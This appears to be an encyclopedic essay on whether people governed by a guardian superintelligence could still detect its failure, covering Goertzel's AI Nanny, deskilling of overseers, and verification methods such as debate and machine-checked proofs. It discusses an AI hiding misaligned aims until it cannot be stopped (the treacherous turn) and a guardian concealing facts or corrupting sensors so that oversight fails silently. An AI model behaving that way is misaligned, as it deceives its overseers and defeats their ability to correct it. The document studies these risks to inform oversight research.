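# Whether people under a guardian superintelligence would keep the capacity to detect its failure

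## What a guardian superintelligence is and what detecting its failure involves

A guardian superintelligence is an artificial intelligence that protects humanity from catastrophe and has no rival of comparable power. "Superintelligence" means a system that far outperforms the best human minds at nearly every kind of intellectual work, including science, planning and persuasion. Nobody has built a guardian. The case for one rests mostly on the worry that technology will give so many people the means of mass destruction that no police force or treaty could monitor them all. But people under a guardian would depend on it for their survival while understanding far less than it does, and they might be unable to tell if it went wrong.

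The political half of the idea comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with one decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine, if nothing else could threaten the machine's existence or thwart its plans. The last case is the one relevant to a guardian.

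Bostrom noted that such a machine might enforce background conditions while remaining almost invisible from day to day. He also noted that when a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad, because the usual correctives are missing. Today a state that ruins its economy may lose out to competitors, its people may emigrate, and more successful societies give its reformers a model. Bostrom lists these as limits on the damage, but they are also sources of evidence. People learn that their own government is failing partly by comparing it with others, and under a guardian there may be no independent society to compare with. He suggested that a good singleton might deliberately maintain a variety of societies within itself. That would restore some of the comparison, but only for failures that affect some of those societies and not others.

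### Goertzel's AI Nanny

In *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) gave the idea an early and unusually concrete form. He feared that AI, synthetic biology and nanotechnology could get out of control or be used by people who meant harm, and he asked readers to imagine a few hundred brilliant, disaffected young scientists working with terrorists. His argument has five premises. Nobody has a practical way to halt technological progress. Progress lets individuals and small groups do more damage with less intelligence and fewer resources. People will become less and less able to monitor what others are developing. An AI Nanny would be much easier to build than a technology that could reliably bring about a good Singularity (a runaway growth of intelligence beyond the human level). A permanent freeze on new technology would be undesirable. He concluded that humanity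 should probably try to build an AI Nanny to keep things stable while people worked out what kind of Singularity they wanted.

Goertzel's Nanny sits at the low end of superintelligence, perhaps as far above humans as humans are above apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance systems, online and in the physical world, and would control a massive number of robots, with links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. Its built-in goals would include strong inhibitions against changing those goals or rapidly changing its own intelligence. It would also help to abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity, and block technologies that threatened its ability to do its job. It would have to cede control of the world to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a figure Goertzel called somewhat arbitrary.

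Two further goals on the list concern human judgment. One is a strong inhibition against actions whose results a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance. The Nanny applies this by predicting what people would think, so people don't need to observe anything themselves. The other is a mandate to stay open-minded when thoughtful humans suggest that it is misinterpreting its goals. That safeguard works only if humans can still notice a misinterpretation, and Goertzel's sketch includes nothing to maintain that ability. His third premise gives reason to doubt that people would have it, because if they cannot monitor one another's laboratories, it is not obvious how they would monitor the Nanny.

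Goertzel called the imprecision of the goals "a tough problem, without a perfect solution", and granted that the Nanny might misread its instruction to be open-minded. He replied only "Oops" to the objection that someone might spot a fatal flaw shortly after the launch, when nobody could undo the mistake. According to the entry on the Nanny at LessWrong, a discussion site, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon doubted that a Nanny would be easier to build than a fully friendly AI, because they thought a safe Nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the same problems. If they are right, a Nanny built early as a stopgap would probably have flawed aims, which makes the ability to notice those flaws more valuable.

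Later proposals relaxed or dropped the 200-year limit. Goertzel (2012), in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity*, allowed for a Nanny that would forestall the Singularity forever. A 2024 proposal for a "guardian AI" has no end date. The system would predict and eliminate every threat to human survival and cap the intelligence of all other minds so that none could rival it.

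By late 2026, a version of the argument had reached the companies that build frontier AI. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reported that some employees of the AI developer Anthropic think humanity will hand authority to superintelligent systems, and in many cases should. The reasoning is that once AI is demonstrably better than people at averting disasters, it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejected the account the same day. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he called it absurd to suggest that he favors surrendering free will, and said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Whatever people at the company believe, the argument depends heavily on AI being demonstrably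 better, which requires someone who can evaluate the evidence and can still do so after the handover.

### Four kinds of failure

Detection helps only if some time passes between the first sign of trouble and the disaster. How much time passes depends on what has gone wrong.

The mildest case is an error in one domain. For example, a guardian that oversees medicine, energy and weapons control might misjudge the long-term effects of one drug, while its aims and the rest of its work remain sound. Such harm usually builds up patient by patient, so people would probably have time, perhaps years, to notice the error before the harm became widespread. The exception is a mistake in the work the guardian exists to do. If it wrongly clears a laboratory's experiments on a pathogen, the outbreak may be the first sign of the error.

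Aims can also drift. An inhibition against changing goals, like the one in Goertzel's design, protects the wording of a goal better than its interpretation. A mandate to block dangerous technologies might at first cover engineered viruses, later powerful private computers, and eventually the teaching of chemistry. Observers could have generations to notice the drift, but no single step would stand out as the first sign, and people tend to judge each step against the world they grew up in.

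Failure is hardest to detect when an AI's aims were wrong from the start and it hid them. LessWrong's *Treacherous Turn* sets out Bostrom's argument that a weak AI with its own aims has reasons to cooperate, because cooperation benefits it and appearing friendly gives programmers less reason to shut it down. Once nobody can stop it, those reasons no longer apply, so on this account there is little or no warning. Goertzel answered in 2016 that a system with limited resources would find it much easier to learn human values than to fake them, since lies quickly become complicated to maintain. If so, an AI with bad aims should slip up visibly while it is still weak, which is sometimes called the "sordid stumble". LessWrong counters that this is less likely because many tasks reward general capability and few reward having exactly human goals. Goertzel's argument also weakens as a system's resources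 grow, so it applies least to a superintelligence.

Neither side of that dispute is very reassuring once a guardian is in place. A guardian has no rival by definition, so it has already passed the point at which, according to Bostrom's argument, the pretense would end. Any slips would have had to come earlier, during development, when people could still decline to hand over power. It is also possible that the guardian's aims would be compatible with human survival for a century and conflict with it only in circumstances that have not yet arisen. In that case, a long time could pass before disaster without any warning signs.

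Finally, somebody might capture the guardian, or faults and tampering might corrupt the machinery it runs on. Goertzel considered whether its developers would install a secret override for themselves. He thought they would have good reason not to, since others who suspected an override would probably capture and torture them for the password, and that an open, international and democratic project would make an override even less likely. A captor who wants wealth or obedience has to use the guardian, which would create visible winners and losers, so there would plausibly be an interval in which people could detect the capture. A captor bent on destruction might leave no such interval. Corruption of sensors and records can disable the warning instruments along with the thing they measure. The failure is then silent, with no warning from the system or its instruments, as in a story by the AI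 safety researcher Paul Christiano in which the measurements stay reassuring while the world goes wrong.

### What people need in order to notice

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), which concerns the oversight of present-day AI, argues that error detection is effective only if the errors are detectable, the overseers are capable of identifying them, and the available interventions work. People may be unable to intervene against a guardian, so the narrower question is whether they could issue a warning and have others listen. Detection then requires evidence that reaches people, the skill to interpret it, an institution that can raise the alarm, and enough trust for people to heed the alarm.

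Getting enough evidence is already hard with much weaker systems. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), humans cannot approve every action of AI agents that do long, complex tasks. The paper recommends human decisions at defined points, along with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight, and would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. This is sensible for an office assistant, but with a guardian it would mean that people see only a selection of what the system does, that another AI may have made the selection, and that people get less evidence the longer the guardian's record stays good.

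People also need skill, since complete records are no use to those who cannot follow them. Goertzel, explaining how a Nanny would spot a rival being developed, compared it to a friendly and highly intelligent person supervising the projects of a room full of chimps. The same comparison suggests that people would struggle to check the Nanny. Their ability to do so can be measured by unaided detection, the share of a specified kind of error that people catch without help from the system they are checking. This share may be high for some errors and close to zero for others, and experimenters have begun to test which failures a weaker observer can notice.

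One able observer is not enough either, because someone who finds that the guardian's harvest forecasts have become inaccurate needs an office that will receive the finding, examine it and publish it. Gaube and colleagues stress that an organization has to assign particular people to oversight, train them and give them a place in its structure. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the power to do so. An inspectorate that meets every month but cannot issue a warning would be an example.

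Trust comes last because the earlier steps are useful only if the public believes the inspectors enough to act, even when the inspectors contradict a system that may have been right for decades.

A warning succeeds only if all four requirements are met. If each had, say, an independent 80% chance of being met, a warning would succeed about 41% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

### Measuring detection

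Experiments on checking mostly measure the combined effect of evidence and skill. They need both the detection rate, which is the share of faulty cases that a checker flags, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of sound cases that the checker flags. Neither rate means much alone, because a checker can catch every fault by flagging every case.

A measure called d′ ("d-prime"), or the sensitivity index, combines the two:

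d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z gives the point on a standard bell curve, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a given proportion of the area lies, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is −1.645. A checker who catches 50% of faults at a false-alarm rate of 5% therefore has a d′ of 0 − (−1.645), or 1.645. A checker who flags half of the faulty cases and half of the sound ones does no better than chance and has a d′ of 0.

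The formula assumes that the evidence from sound cases and from faulty cases follows two bell curves of equal width, and d′ is the distance between their peaks. It does not measure how suspicious the checker chooses to be. With d′ fixed at 1.645, a checker who accepts false alarms in 20% of sound cases will catch about 79% of the faults, while one who accepts them in only 1% will catch about 25%. A rise in the detection rate may therefore reflect more suspicion and no gain in skill.

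False alarms matter more when faults are rare, as they presumably would be under a good guardian. Suppose one decision in a thousand is faulty and the checker from the worked case reviews 100,000 of them. The checker catches 50 of the 100 faults and raises 4,995 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine. For the cautious checker, about one alarm in forty is genuine, but it misses three faults in four. A checker that performs respectably in a laboratory can therefore still raise so many false alarms that the public learns to ignore its warnings.

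Calculating any of these figures requires knowing which cases were faulty, and experimenters usually know because they planted the faults themselves. A guardian could turn on humanity only once, so people's ability to detect that event can't be measured as a rate. But d′ can measure how well they catch the guardian's individual mistakes.

### Four views

Some writers expect people under a guardian to lose the capacity to detect its failure, because skills and institutions decay when a better system does the work. Others think people could keep it if they deliberately kept practicing and accepted the burden of doing so. A third group thinks people would not need it, since a guardian fit to protect the world could check itself better than they could. A fourth thinks the capacity is useful only if observers are independent of the guardian, so that their reports would change if it failed.

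## The view that people would lose the capacity

Most writers who expect people to lose this capacity think it would happen even under a good guardian, because people would stop practicing the work it does well. The argument is older than modern AI and comes from the control rooms of automated industrial plants.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that an engineer who automates a plant because its operators are unreliable still leaves them the tasks the engineer could not work out how to automate. The operators usually have to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

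Operators who lose the skill of controlling a plant also get worse at diagnosing its faults. An experienced operator changes the plant's output with a few adjustments, and the output moves smoothly to its new level. When an inexperienced operator tries this, the output swings back and forth around the target. The skill fades without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been watching may now perform like an inexperienced one. After taking over, that operator will struggle to tell whether an odd reading comes from a fault in the plant or from their own clumsy correction a moment earlier.

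People also retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and they acquire it by trying things and seeing the results, so classroom teaching without practice does little. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. A permanent guardian's first overseers would include doctors, engineers and weapons inspectors who had once done the work themselves, but fifty years later there might be none. If people tested their ability to check the guardian during its first decade, the results could be reassuring only because of experience that later overseers might lack.

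Vigilance experiments found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on a display where very little happens. Plants therefore use automatic alarms, but someone must still notice when an alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also "camouflage" a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. Similarly, a guardian that made up for each poor harvest with stored grain could keep the shops full while the farmland failed.

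Bainbridge also described a difficulty unrelated to fading skill. If a computer decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, nobody can check its decisions as it makes them. The operator can only judge whether they seem acceptable. But if the plant's owners installed the computer because human judgment was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis for that judgment either. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". Practice can't solve the problem, because people never had the capacity. They might still be able to judge results, as a patient can tell that a treatment has failed without being able to follow the surgeon's decisions.

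She did not think deskilling was inevitable, and suggested a short period of manual control in every shift, or practice on simulators. Her last irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need a human to step in, may require the greatest investment in training. A guardian would be an extreme case, because the better it worked, the less reason people would see to pay for the training.

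### Overseeing AI agents

The operators Bainbridge described lost their skills because a machine had taken over their work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little direct human involvement. It adds that "oversight degrades the overseer", meaning that supervision itself harms the people doing it.

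People who use an agent typically have to approve its actions, and after many requests they stop paying close attention, which is known as approval fatigue. The agent also produces plans, reasoning and intermediate results faster than anyone can read them properly, so people take shortcuts. Experienced programmers treat an agent's plan as a faithful account of what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its tests. These shortcuts are practical, but each one leaves people with one less chance to look for evidence or question a conclusion. Beginners may be worse off, because they may never acquire the basic skills they would need to step in.

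Mitchell and colleagues then describe a possible feedback loop. Developers commonly train AI systems on human feedback and evaluate deployed agents partly by how users respond. A tired overseer tends to approve a fluent rationale or a summary that is easy to skim. If developers count that approval as success, training will favor confident and oversimplified summaries, which make careful checking even rarer. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the outputs people approve differ from the correct ones.

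A guardian could have the same trouble even if nobody retrained it. Suppose that over a century people complained less and less often that Goertzel's Nanny had misread its goals. The Nanny might be interpreting its goals well, or fewer people might be able to recognize a misinterpretation, and the number of complaints would not show which.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper. The loop it describes is a hypothesis assembled from separate findings, some of them self-reports and early studies, and nobody has yet measured the whole loop in operation. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines. They answer that a search engine returns documents for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorize as it goes along, and that capabilities are improving faster than people can adapt.

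AI has improved quickly. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), human experts with doctorates score about 65% on GPQA, a test of doctoral-level science. The strongest AI baseline scored 39% when the test came out in late 2023, and the leading model scored about 94% in 2026. But this speed is mainly a problem during the transition to a guardian. People under a guardian might have centuries to adapt, and the risk then is that they adapt by no longer checking it.

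### A conservatorship for everyone

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, offers a reason people might let this happen even if they could see it coming. He imagines an artificial general intelligence that, much like a guardian superintelligence, acts in humanity's best interests and puts the whole species under a conservatorship, the legal arrangement in which a guardian makes decisions for somebody who cannot make them in their own interest. Once the AI reliably decides better than people do, anyone who insists on deciding for themselves gets worse results, so people stop deciding, and their critical thinking and decision-making fade from disuse. The computer scientist Stuart Russell voiced a similar worry to CNN (2023), that people who depend on AI might lose "the incentive to learn and to be capable of anything".

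Krook's AI chooses people's dinners, jobs and partners. A guardian that only prevented catastrophes could leave those choices to people, who might remain sharp, independent and argumentative in most of their lives. But they would still stop using the skills needed to check the guardian, such as judging whether an experiment on a virus is safe, because those are skills in the fields it takes over.

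Another difference is that a court can review an ordinary conservator's conduct and end the arrangement, because judges and the experts who advise them are at least as competent as the conservator. No such court would oversee humanity's conservator.

### Why a rational organization keeps less skill

Krook claims that keeping human decision-making would become illogical, but he does not calculate what people would give up or gain. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, make this calculation for a simpler case, an organization whose staff check work for a particular kind of error with the help of an automated checker.

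Three sources supply evidence in their model: basic checks that require no special expertise, the skill of the staff, and the checker. Each is independent of the others, so their contributions to the square of d′ add up:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

The organization accepts false alarms in 5% of sound cases, so its detection rate is Φ(d′ − 1.645). The function Φ is the inverse of z and converts a number of standard deviations into a proportion.

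In this formula, additional evidence improves detection less when an organization already has plenty. Suppose the basic evidence contributes 0.25 and the staff have a skill of 0.48. With a weak checker that contributes 2.25, they catch about 53% of errors together, and one more unit of skill would raise that to about 64%. With a strong checker that contributes 16, they already catch 99.3%, and another unit of skill would add only about 0.2 percentage points. The extra unit would add about 16 points during a breakdown of the strong checker, but only then.

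Skill also costs money to maintain. In the model, 15% of it disappears every period, and the organization can replace it by paying for training or by having staff do some of the routine work by hand, which gives up the speed and volume of automation. It chooses the mix that minimizes these costs plus the expected harm from missed errors. It bears all of that harm itself, and it knows that skills decay and that the checker sometimes fails. Nobody in the model is lazy or overconfident. When the checker improves, the last unit of skill is no longer worth its cost, so the organization keeps less skill.

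Gan and Gan ran the model with three checkers. In each case the checker works for a long time and then fails, and the organization immediately starts to rebuild its skill.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Errors caught while the checker works | When it first fails | After 5 periods | After 10 periods |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
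| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organization has no routine practice and provides only a little training. When that checker first fails, staff catch 21.5% of errors, not much more than the 12.6% that people with no special training would catch.

The organization with the strongest checker is still better off overall, missing 8.8% of errors over a long run of working and failed periods, against 15.0% with the weakest checker. It does worse only during failures, when it misses 41.3% against 23.0%. By its own standard, accepting this in exchange for better performance the rest of the time is the right choice. Organizations that don't bear the full harm of errors accept even worse performance during failures. With the middle checker, one that bears 30% of the harm catches only 23% of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50% for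 one that bears all of it.

These outcomes are simulated, and Gan and Gan chose the parameters to illustrate the mechanism, so 21.5% is not an estimate for any real workplace. The direction of the effect is more robust. In a simplified two-period version, they prove that a better checker never leads the organization to invest more in skill if the checker and the basic evidence together can already catch at least half of the errors. The proof assumes that skill and the checker substitute for one another, but some tools make expert interpretation more valuable. Cheap training might also keep people competent. Researchers have measured weaker unaided performance in medicine and aviation after routine automation, but they have not shown that this mechanism caused it.

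### From an outage to a silent failure

In the last columns of the table, the organization with the strongest checker has nearly caught up after ten periods. It recovers because everyone in the model knows at once that the checker has stopped working and begins rebuilding immediately. A guardian, however, might fail silently. Nobody would then have a reason to start rebuilding, and people's skill would stay low for as long as the failure went unnoticed.

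Detection could also be worse than 21.5%, because that figure assumes staff know to disregard a broken checker. Gan and Gan don't calculate what happens if staff don't know it is broken, but their formula can be extended to this case. If the strongest checker fails by rating every case as sound, and staff give its readings their usual weight, they catch about 7% of errors and still raise false alarms in 5% of sound cases, which is little better than chance. If the weakest checker failed in the same way, they would catch about 62% of errors, because they would have more skill of their own and rely less on the machine.

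Rebuilding the skill would be harder too. In the model, a unit of training costs the same however little skill remains, which is reasonable if a company can hire teachers from elsewhere. After several generations under a guardian, there might be no teachers left, and the textbooks and simulators might all come from the guardian. The model leaves out this problem, which Bainbridge raised about later generations.

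Under the model, however, a rational society might have reason to keep more skill than a rational company would. If the guardian were far more capable than people, human checking would add almost nothing while it worked, so the skill would be valuable only because the guardian might fail. A company that loses its skill risks an ordinary business loss, but a society would risk losing everything, so even a small probability of failure could justify a large expense, as long as a warning could still do some good. People may not actually make this calculation, or may stop making it after two hundred years without an incident.

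### Institutions that no longer need people

Skilled individuals also need an institution that will listen to them, and there is a separate argument that such institutions would decay. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that governments and economies serve human interests as well as they do partly because people deliberately control them, through things like voting and consumer choice, and partly because these systems cannot run without people. Kulveit and colleagues think the second reason is easy to overlook because it has always been present.

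Governments are their clearest example. A state that lives on taxes needs productive citizens, so it has a reason to educate them and take some account of their wishes. It also needs soldiers and police, who can refuse an order or stand aside during an uprising. Even a totalitarian state has to find people to staff its security forces. Rentier states, which live on oil revenue or similar income, depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them. If AI produced most of the wealth and did the work of officials, soldiers and judges, every state could come to resemble a rentier state, but one that no longer needed human enforcers.

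Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with human influence, but institutions' dependence on people also gives the public information. An official who has to carry out a policy sees what it does, and a soldier who refuses an order reveals that somebody gave it. When people leave these jobs, the public loses witnesses as well as influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* also argues that people can question human officials, but AI decisions may be too complex for meaningful human review, and any review may depend on more AI. An inspectorate might keep its budget and legal powers while its staff read only AI-written summaries.

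People could begin to lose the capacity before a guardian takes over. Kulveit and colleagues describe "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people stop developing a skill because they expect machines to take it over. A student who thinks a guardian will soon be responsible for preventing pandemics has little reason to spend ten years becoming a virologist. Regulators already have some trouble finding independent expertise. According to the World Economic Forum article, the European Union's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates.

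Kulveit and colleagues caution against relying on institutions to restrain one another, as when the state restrains companies and the public restrains the state. They argue that influence between institutions can do harm as easily as good, and that solving a problem in one place often moves it to another. For example, a state might tax AI companies and pay an income to everyone who had lost their job. Citizens would then depend on the state for their living, and the state would no longer need their labor for its revenue.

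Part of this argument does not apply to a guardian. *Gradual Disempowerment* attributes much of the pressure to remove people to competition, because a company or country that keeps humans in charge falls behind those that don't. A guardian would face no such pressure, so it could keep slow human inspectors if its goals favored doing so. But the inspectors would then depend entirely on those goals. The guardian could stop listening to them without running short of anything, while a government that ignores its citizens may run short of taxes or soldiers.

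### Whether truthful AI would warn people

The main objection to *Gradual Disempowerment* is that AI would tell people what was happening. Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, doubts that everyone could lose power this way unless the AI were misaligned, meaning that its aims differed from what people want. If AI were aligned, the leaders of states and AI companies could ask truthful superintelligent assistants where events were heading, and would have strong selfish reasons to act on the answer. Davidson therefore finds it more plausible that power would concentrate in a small group of people. He guesses that all humans losing power despite aligned AI is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment. He adds that people would have time to understand a gradual problem and respond to it.

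Defenders of the argument reply that an AI working for a ministry would serve the ministry's interests, not necessarily the minister's, and that formal authority does not guarantee control. For example, the British government acts in the name of the king, but he decides very little of what it does. Davidson himself, trying to make the argument as convincing as possible, suggests that people might not want the truth. In his version, most people would choose assistants that played down the long-term danger. A minority would keep truthful ones, and everyone else would take the minority's warnings as an attack on their own status.

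These replies concern whether people would get a truthful warning and heed it. A more basic problem for detection is that the objection assumes the assistants are truthful, which is what people would need to find out. Truthful assistants will warn people of trouble, and it may not matter that nobody can check them, but untruthful ones will offer reassurance. Somebody with no skill of their own who heard "all is well" could not tell which kind of assistant was speaking. Davidson gives a good reason to think that people with aligned AI might not suffer from losing the capacity, but he does not show that they would keep it. His point about responding to gradual problems as they develop also depends on somebody noticing them.

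Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different objection, from sociology. He objects that in *Gradual Disempowerment* and similar scenarios, every feedback makes the danger worse and society slides toward catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks this doesn't fit the history of technology, in which people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and countermovements, and sometimes reverse a trend that looked unstoppable. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

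This is a fair criticism of any claim that the loss is inevitable, and it is strongest before a guardian takes power, when people can still refuse to hand over the work. Afterwards, people would have little reason to oppose a guardian that kept everyone safe and fed. Still, Jedlička's list of social mechanisms includes reactance, the tendency to resist apparent threats to one's freedom. Some people might insist on practicing their own medicine or inspecting their own laboratories just because the guardian had offered to do it for them. They would get worse results, at least while the guardian worked properly, but they might be the only people left with the skill to notice if it failed.

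## The view that people could keep the capacity

Bainbridge thought that operators whose judgment was worse than a computer's had no sound basis for checking its decisions. This is untrue for some kinds of work, because confirming an answer takes far less effort and ability than finding it. People could keep checking such work long after they had lost the skill to do it. Other checks do require skill, and the case that people would keep that skill depends on whether a guardian would teach them and whether they would want to learn.

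### Checking a multiplication without repeating it

In 1977 the Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that shows how much less work it can take to check a calculation than to do it. The test checks the multiplication of matrices, which are grids of numbers. Weather forecasts, engineering models and AI systems all depend on multiplying matrices, and the ordinary method takes about n³ steps for two grids with n rows and n columns.

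Suppose a machine receives matrices A and B and returns a matrix C, which it claims is their product. The checker picks a random list r of n zeros and ones and finds out whether

A(Br) = Cr

This means multiplying B by r, multiplying A by the result, and comparing the answer with C times r. Multiplying a matrix by a list takes only about n² steps, so one round takes about 3n². If C is correct, the two always match.

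For example, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the machine returns a C with 51 in place of 50. With r = (1, 0), both sides equal (19, 43), and the check misses the error because the zero in r cancels the column containing the error. With r = (0, 1), the left side is (22, 50) and the right side is (22, 51), so C must be wrong. Of the two remaining lists, (1, 1) exposes the error and (0, 0) misses it.

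If C contains an error, at least half of the possible lists reveal it. For any wrong entry, the lists form pairs that differ only in the position that multiplies that entry. Switching from one list to its partner changes the mismatch in that row by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both, and at least one of them reveals the error. A wrong C passes one round with a probability of at most 1/2, and twenty rounds with a probability of at most 1/2²⁰, which is less than one in a million.

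If n is 10,000, ordinary multiplication takes about a trillion steps, while twenty rounds of the test take about 6 billion, roughly 170 times fewer. The saving grows with the size of the matrices.

Unlike human inspectors looking for rare faults, the test never raises a false alarm, because a correct product always passes. It works equally well against a machine that is far more intelligent than the checker and is trying to deceive it, since intelligence doesn't help predict a fair coin toss.

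### Questioning a stronger party

Some claims are too complicated to check from the answer alone, but a checker can test them by asking questions. Computer scientists call this an interactive proof. A checker with limited computing power questions a prover that may have unlimited power and may be lying. An honest prover can convince the checker of a true claim, but no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

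In a common illustration, a person who cannot tell red from green has a companion who insists that two otherwise identical balls differ in color. The person hides the balls, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks whether they have changed places. If the colors differ, the companion answers correctly every time, but if they are the same, the companion can only guess and has less than a one-in-a-million chance of being right twenty times in a row. After enough correct answers, the person can be almost certain that the colors differ, even though they still cannot see the difference.

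In 1990 the cryptographer Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved that interactive proofs can settle every question in a class called PSPACE. These are the problems a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, even if solving them would take longer than the age of the universe. But the method only works for mathematical questions, and most questions about a guardian's conduct aren't mathematical.

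Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed a related method for questions in ordinary language. Two AIs each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks one winner based on which AI said the most useful true things. In one of their examples, an AI recommends a vacation in Bali, its opponent objects that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time, and the first AI replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the objection or the reply, and only has to evaluate the reply.

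A short debate can settle a large question because it follows a single line of argument. Suppose an AI claims that there are 78,499 prime numbers below a million, one more than the true figure. It has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the two figures add up to 78,499, at least one must be false, and the opponent identifies a false one. The AI then has to divide that half in the same way. After about twenty divisions they are arguing over a single number, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has done some addition and one easy test, without counting the primes.

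Irving and colleagues proved that debate lets a judge with modest computing power settle any question in PSPACE, provided both AIs argue perfectly. With a single AI supplying evidence, the judge can settle only questions whose answers are easy to check once found. They present the theorem as an analogy, since real debaters won't be perfect and human judges are not algorithms. In their one small experiment, a simple image classifier could see only six pixels, and debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%.

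The method depends on their central claim that in a debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which they describe as an empirical matter. The honest debater must be able to find the flaw in a false argument, which in the original theory could take an astronomical number of steps. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest AI can win with a manageable amount of computation even if its opponent uses far more. True arguments must also persuade the judge better than false ones, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) point out in *Confirmation bias* that human biases make this uncertain.

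Two more of debate's requirements are especially hard to meet under a guardian. One is that the debaters can't fake the evidence they reveal. Irving and colleagues note that nobody can usefully debate how a coin landed if the coin stays hidden, and a guardian that runs the world's sensors could hide many other facts. The other is a second AI of similar ability. Since a guardian has no rival, its opponent would probably have to be a copy of itself, and people would be relying on the two copies to compete in earnest.

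### A proof too long to read

Machine-checked mathematics needs no opponent, and a case from 2026 showed how much a weak checker can verify. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about a function that governs the distribution of the prime numbers. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that he made it with Anthropic's AI model Claude and published about 17 million lines of code, with no paper for people to read. Written versions had run to more than 250,000 pages, so reading one at a hundred pages a day would take almost seven years.

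The code is in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, explains that a formal proof is one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a small program called the kernel does this by confirming that each step follows from earlier ones by a permitted rule, which doesn't require understanding the proof's strategy.

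A day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof was correct. Dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same exported file. The checking programs worked from this file, which cannot run as a program, so any malicious code in the original could not interfere with them. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives the file's size as about 62 gigabytes. One checker accepted it in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads, and another took 28 minutes on 80. People still had to read the formal statement of the hypothesis and the definitions behind it, but specialists had already vetted these for Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.

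Mathematicians may need years to work out why a formal proof succeeds, but knowing that a claim is true may be enough for detecting failure. Formal proofs have also become much faster to produce. Hales recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines. In 2026, Anthropic's AI formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines and 11 days. People could reasonably require a guardian to prove certain claims this way before accepting them, since the guardian would do the work.

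But people would have to trust the proof checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) describes how a false proof got past two separate checkers in July 2026, although Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after the bug was reported. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

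The response was a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a false theorem, provided that standard set theory is consistent. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) argues that this guards against flaws in Lean's logic as well as programming mistakes. It was also the checker that took 3 minutes 15 seconds over the Riemann proof. But Claude wrote con-leche and its soundness proof, under Joachim Breitner's close supervision, and Alpöge had used Claude to produce the proof that con-leche was checking. The result doesn't depend on con-leche, because other people had written some of the other checkers that accepted it, but under a guardian there might be no other checkers.

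### Whether a good guardian would teach people to check it

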